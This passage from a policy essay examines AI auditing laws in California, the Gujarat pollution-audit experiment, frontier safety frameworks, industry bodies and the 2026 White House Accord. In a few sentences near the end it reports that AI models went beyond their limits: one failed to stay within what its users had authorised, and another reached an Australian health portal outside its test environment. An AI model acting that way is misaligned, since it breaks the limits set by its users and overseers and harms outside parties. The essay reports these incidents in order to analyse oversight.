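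The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), regulates people who audit AI systems' controls for compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the same agency before selling such audits in California. To register, they mostly have to pay a fee and supply information such as their methods and qualifications, and they do not have to pass an examination. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Accountants can meet many of the duties by following their own profession's rules.

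The law also tries to keep auditors independent. An auditor may not judge its own work or have a financial interest likely to affect its judgement. It may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited system while employed by the developer in the previous 12 months. Staff may not negotiate for a job with the developer during an audit, but the law does not stop them from taking one once the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

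Neither law gives the auditor power over a release. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer, not to the state or the public. Organizations designated under SB 813 must send the state an annual report on their own methods and funding, but it need not include their findings about any model.

| | Who licenses the checker | Must a developer use it? | What the developer gains | Who can stop a release |
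|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's proposal | A new federal agency recognises the Forum | Yes, above set limits | Rivals face the same rules | The Forum, or the agency through a court |
| Regulatory markets | The government | Yes | A choice of regulator | The licensed regulator |
| SB 813 | California's Government Operations Agency | No | Evidence for use in court | Nobody |
| AB 1405 | The same agency, by registration | No | A report on its controls | Nobody |

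The laws may still matter because they address an obstacle that has stopped stronger ones. Several California bills proposed compulsory AI audits, but the legislature had enacted none of them by July 2026. The committee's analysis concludes that the main difficulty was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. It quotes a letter from business groups that called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Once the state has a register and a list of expert organizations, a later law could require developers to use them.

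### Who pays the auditor

SB 813 lets a developer pay the organization that assesses it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Illinois's audit law has a similar condition. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor that charges $2 million a year whatever it finds would still gain $8 million from a friendly report if that report brought it four more years of work.

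An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence on how much this matters. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got work and were paid.

Starting in 1996, certain highly polluting plants in Gujarat needed a yearly audit. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed qualifications and a certificate renewable every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor for a false report.

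Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

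- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit;
- engineering colleges went back to the plants without warning and repeated 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

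The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants, which showed how accurate audits were under the old system.

Auditing under the old system was very inaccurate. For smoke and dust particles, auditors reported that 7% of readings broke the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19%. A figure in that range let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

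The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it was randomly assigned to than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary). The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

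Under honest audits, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had more reason to fear the regulator. When its own inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

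Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could bribe a better-paid auditor whose work was not back-checked, and an auditor who still needed plants to hire it would want a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors over a longer period. A tentative estimate, using rough figures for the damage from pollution, put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

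Gujarat's regulator later approved changes to its system in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which funds and reviews such studies and supported this one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new rules required auditors to be assigned at random, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee.

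### What the AI schemes adopt from Gujarat

Existing laws don't go as far as the proposals and are closest to the old Gujarat system. California and Illinois let the developer choose and pay its auditor, and neither state requires anyone to repeat the auditor's tests. Their rules on conflicts of interest are sensible, but the old Gujarat system had sensible rules too.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
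|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat's experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| California's laws | The developer | The developer | The state, if someone reports misconduct |
| Regulatory markets | The developer | The developer | The government, by checking results |
| Anthropic's framework | Possibly the government, at random in high-stakes cases | Possibly a common fund | The government, by rating evaluators |
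| Thomas's proposal | The Forum, if it does the audits | Members' compulsory fees | The supervising agency |

Anthropic's framework comes closest to the experiment, though it offers random assignment and shared funding only as options. The developers who signed the White House Accord have also promised outside audits, which will raise the same questions. Thomas's body would separate the auditor's pay from any one developer, since members could not choose their examiners, just as brokerages cannot at FINRA. The body would still depend on developers as a group for money, so the supervising agency would have to do the back-checks.

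Test results would be easier to back-check for AI models than for factories, because a model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them. A plant's smoke changes from day to day, so two honest people can get different readings. If an auditor reports that a model refused 99% of a set of dangerous requests, a second team can put the same requests to the same version and should get nearly the same figure. But an AI auditor may also have to judge whether a safety framework is adequate or whether a developer tested for long enough. Two competent auditors could disagree about that, so a formula could not set an auditor's bonus by how far the two judgments differ.

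Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organizations could assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, each would audit the same developers repeatedly and might hope for consulting work from them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as they probably would with frontier models. They add that when there are few auditors, each may have more reason to protect its reputation, but that recent American experience with financial auditing suggests this is not enough. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a body to oversee company auditors but left companies to hire and pay them.

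Plant operators in Gujarat also knew that the regulator would read an honest report and might cut off their electricity in response. California's Attorney General can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but under AB 1405 an auditor that discovers such a breach must tell the developer and doesn't have to tell anyone else.

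## Self-regulation by AI developers

AI developers already regulate themselves individually, by writing their own safety frameworks, and jointly, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum and, since September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### How a capability threshold can stop a release

Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps:

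1. The developer describes a capability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as being able to guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon. This description is the capability threshold.
2. Its staff test each new model against the threshold. They try to get the model's best performance, because a determined criminal would do the same.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer must add stronger safeguards before release.
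4. If the safeguards are not ready, the release waits.

In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It still released the model, but because of the threshold it added filters against requests for help with such weapons and tightened protection of the model's weights.

Thresholds written in words leave the developer a lot of room for interpretation. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model that would "significantly help" a novice make a weapon. In a trial on a harmless practice task, 30% of novices succeed with the model and 20% succeed with only a search engine. The developer could call that a 50% improvement and add safeguards, or call it a ten-percentage-point improvement and release the model as it is. If the framework set a limit of five percentage points, the developer could not release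 the model without changes.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained that safety frameworks sometimes lacked specific numbers, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. They wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a threshold breach to the release decision, so the threshold was not binding.

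A company can also have a framework without having thought hard about it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a sample framework, based mainly on the European Code of Practice, that companies can copy (METR, 2025). METR warned that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders invited other companies to join if they developed frontier models, were committed to safety, and were willing to share research and work on joint projects, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Forum has published technical reports on how to write and apply safety frameworks, and these reports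 give its members a common vocabulary.

The Frontier Model Forum's most practical product is an agreement to share information about dangers, which all its members had signed by March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information members can share: weaknesses in their models, such as a new way around the safeguards; threats, such as a group trying to steal weights; and worrying capabilities, such as a model's unexpected skill at cyberattacks.

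Sharing ways to bypass safeguards with other developers can prevent harm without slowing anyone down. If OpenAI's testers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a virus, the same prompt may work on a rival's model, and the rival can fix the problem before criminals find it. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of such prompts and used them to improve their safeguards. It gave no figures, and outsiders cannot check the claim because the exchange is confidential. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. That would matter because xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies with failing grades in the *AI Safety Index*, were not among its six members at the end of 2024.

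Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's accounts of the agreement do not mention inspections or penalties. A member that keeps quiet about a dangerous capability therefore risks little, even if the others find out later. The Forum could presumably exclude a company that no longer met its membership criteria, but the company could keep selling the same models. The nuclear operators' institute, by contrast, inspected its members regularly, and its grades affected their insurance premiums.

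### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

American antitrust law generally lets a company hold back its own product, but an agreement among competitors to hold back theirs may be an illegal restraint of trade, even if their motives are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors may not justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who defended an agreement to delay their models by saying that racing to release them is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

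Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. If several developers agreed to wait three months before releasing their models and the delay cost their customers $200 million, they could owe $600 million.

Agreements about how to test models carry less antitrust risk than agreements about when to release them, because courts usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against any harm to competition. Developers could probably adopt the same test for biological risk without much legal danger, but also agreeing that nobody would release a model until everybody had passed would be riskier. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

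Antitrust law makes developers' conditional promises to slow down harder to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that they would do so only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. That would require an agreement, which the American companies may not be free to make with one another unless Congress permits it. An antitrust exemption would remove that obstacle but would not bring in the Chinese companies.

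### A proposed standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a stronger body than the Forum. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model for it is FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. It would have FINRA's functions, but not its compulsory membership or government supervisor.

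Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a joint arrangement with the government. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the work stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. 李 relays this account from unnamed sources in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

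Under the September plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the government's testing centre, which some of them thought had too few resources.

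The planners had also not settled who would have to take part. They did not expect to cover Meta or most other developers of downloadable models at first, but might add them once their models became capable enough. Leaving these developers out would make the first standards easier to agree on, but would exempt models that nobody can recall after release. Including them would let three companies that mostly sell hosted services set the terms for competitors with a different business model. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has already accused the big laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

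### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight promises about AI, including to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the model weights and publish reports on the models. Apple joined in 2024. No agency checked whether the companies kept these promises, so researchers tried to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to break its model, and scores all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024.

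Two researchers separately answered each of the 480 questions. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also promotes the models. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce either. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

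A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security that could help thieves. Some of the companies also built few models of their own, so they had few model weights to protect. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. Brundage (2026) argues more broadly that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

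The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members were also among the richest companies and could afford staff to write safety reports. Wang and colleagues also gave members credit for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but this credit was worth only about three percentage points, so it explains little of the gap.

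It is also unclear whether the promises changed what companies did. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted that companies might have taken many of these steps anyway. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the promises they had made to the outgoing administration. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Both had scored above 70% in the study, so declining to comment did not necessarily mean that a company had given up on safety, but it left the public without a promise to rely on.

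### Grades in 2026

The *AI Safety Index* covers more recent conduct. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, based on 37 indicators. The final grades are averages of the experts' grades.

| | Overall | Safety framework | Plans for existential risk |
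|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The companies' ranking is more reliable than their letter grades. The experts chose their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and on two of its indicators companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A different panel might have given Anthropic a B instead of a C+, but it would probably still have ranked Anthropic above xAI.

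National law does not explain the ranking well. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest rules. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published safety frameworks, and the reviewers attributed their grades largely to Chinese regulation. A filing system can therefore raise a company's standard a little even if the company has no policy of its own.

### Late and missing release reports

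A safety report is most useful before or at the time of release, but some developers have published theirs late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the initial release experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later.

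Google and OpenAI could both claim to have followed their own policies because each decided for itself what counted as a release or a frontier model. OpenAI had the better reason, since it could say GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model when it already sold more capable ones, whereas anyone could use Google's "experimental" model for three weeks without seeing its safety test results. Since January 2026, California has required a report by the day of release for models above its threshold, so a large developer can no longer delay the report by calling a public release experimental.

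### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic replaced that promise in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

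Suppose Anthropic discovers a danger that will take four months to fix, and its nearest rival is two months behind. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop for four months and the rival would overtake it. Under the new policy, Anthropic could decide that two months is not a significant lead and continue. The change removes the promise to stop in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest.

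A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops alone, customers may move to a less careful developer, and Anthropic loses money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. Gan's model of three laboratories supports this argument, since rivals only partly slow down when one laboratory does. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should also withdraw it openly, so that nobody relies on it.

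But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Outsiders valued the promise because it seemed to bind the company even when keeping it would be expensive. Its removal shows that a company can cancel such a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, without anyone's permission. Under a licensing law, a developer would have to persuade a regulator or a legislature to release it from a similar duty.

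According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some of them cite their competitors' behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. These four companies rank highest in the index, so the retreat involves the developers that had promised the most.

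Long-term contracts may make a future pause harder still. An opinion article on Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel is about $3.5 billion a month, whether or not the company trains anything. During a pause, Anthropic could use the computers to serve customers with existing models, but it would need enough revenue from those models to pay for capacity it had ordered for better ones.

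### Models that developers held back

Two months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic restricted access to the most capable model it had built, though no law required it to. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and could write programs to exploit them for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic limited the model to a small group of partners and gave up sales to everyone else. On 2 June it added another 150 organisations to the group, according to Fortune (2026).

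The decision suggests that a developer may act more cautiously than its written policy requires. But it was easier than holding back a model in a close race, because Anthropic appeared to be ahead of its rivals in finding software flaws, and the partners gave it revenue and favourable publicity. A general release also followed soon, in June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards.

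OpenAI imposed limits on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after classifying it as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and sold a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The threshold worked much as it should in this case, because a test result led to a restriction that customers could see. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose the level and decided which restrictions were enough.

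Later that month OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the Mythos decision, because OpenAI cancelled a public launch while its main competitors kept selling their models.

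OpenAI's interests also favoured caution. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the Hugging Face break-in could have led to stricter laws. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra during the delay, so it had to forgo an improvement but not its whole business. A better test of self-regulation would be a model that works well for paying customers but endangers other people. Mythos Preview comes closest, since the flaws it found were valuable to its users but dangerous to everyone else.

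During testing, OpenAI's AI got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes several incidents, including this one, in which developers' models reached systems outside their test environments.

A developer that is careful about releases may still be slow to admit mistakes, because it can expect praise for holding back a model but an investigation for reporting a break-in. Until the developer reports a break-in, the victim may not know that anything happened. California's reporting deadlines would not have helped Australia much, because developers send those reports to Californian officials and the law defines an incident narrowly.

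In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" alongside six governments. The companies promised to provide early warnings, allow some independent testing and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

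### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Accord includes xAI, which has not joined the Frontier Model Forum, but not Forum members Microsoft and Amazon.

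The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
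4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to write common standards. They accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

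Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, and does not specify what an auditor must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method either. Each company can choose its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false reports. Like the audits in Illinois, the Accord's audits check whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether they are strict enough.

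On 3 December the companies met officials from Trump's AI task force and agreed on dates, which CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

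The dates improve on the 2023 promises because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. But the minimum standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor may start work before the company has decided which standards it will be audited against. The companies promised only to "aim" for the date of the board meeting.

The Accord meets some of the conditions that helped nuclear operators and other groups control their members, but not the hardest ones:

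| Condition | White House Accord |
|---|---|
| Few members | Yes, six companies |
| Shared reputation | Partly, since an accident at one could bring stricter laws for all |
| Regular inspection | Promised, but with no set frequency or method |
| Real sanctions | None |
| Public backstop | No supervising agency, though officials have some powers under other laws |

The board committees come closest to providing a sanction, because directors can dismiss an executive who ignores an auditor. Their independence will vary. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. A committee would be stronger at a company without a controlling shareholder, provided its members understood the audit.

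Other laws could make parts of the Accord enforceable. If a company wrote its new controls into its published safety framework, California could penalise it for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include one that advertised an independent audit it never had. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring. Officials who have just endorsed self-regulation may be reluctant to punish a company for doing it badly.

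Developers are still signing new pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development after a meeting with King Charles. Wang and her co-authors had recommended that companies make fewer vague promises and publish evidence of how they keep their commitments, for instance in a report after six months. The Accord does not require such a report.

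None of the Accord's deadlines had passed by early December, so nobody could know whether the companies would meet them. It was also unknown which auditors they would choose, whether those auditors would test models without safeguards, and whether the public would see any findings. The best evidence that the Accord works would be a company delaying a profitable release because its auditor objected. Unless somebody published the reason for the delay, outsiders could easily assume that the model was not finished.
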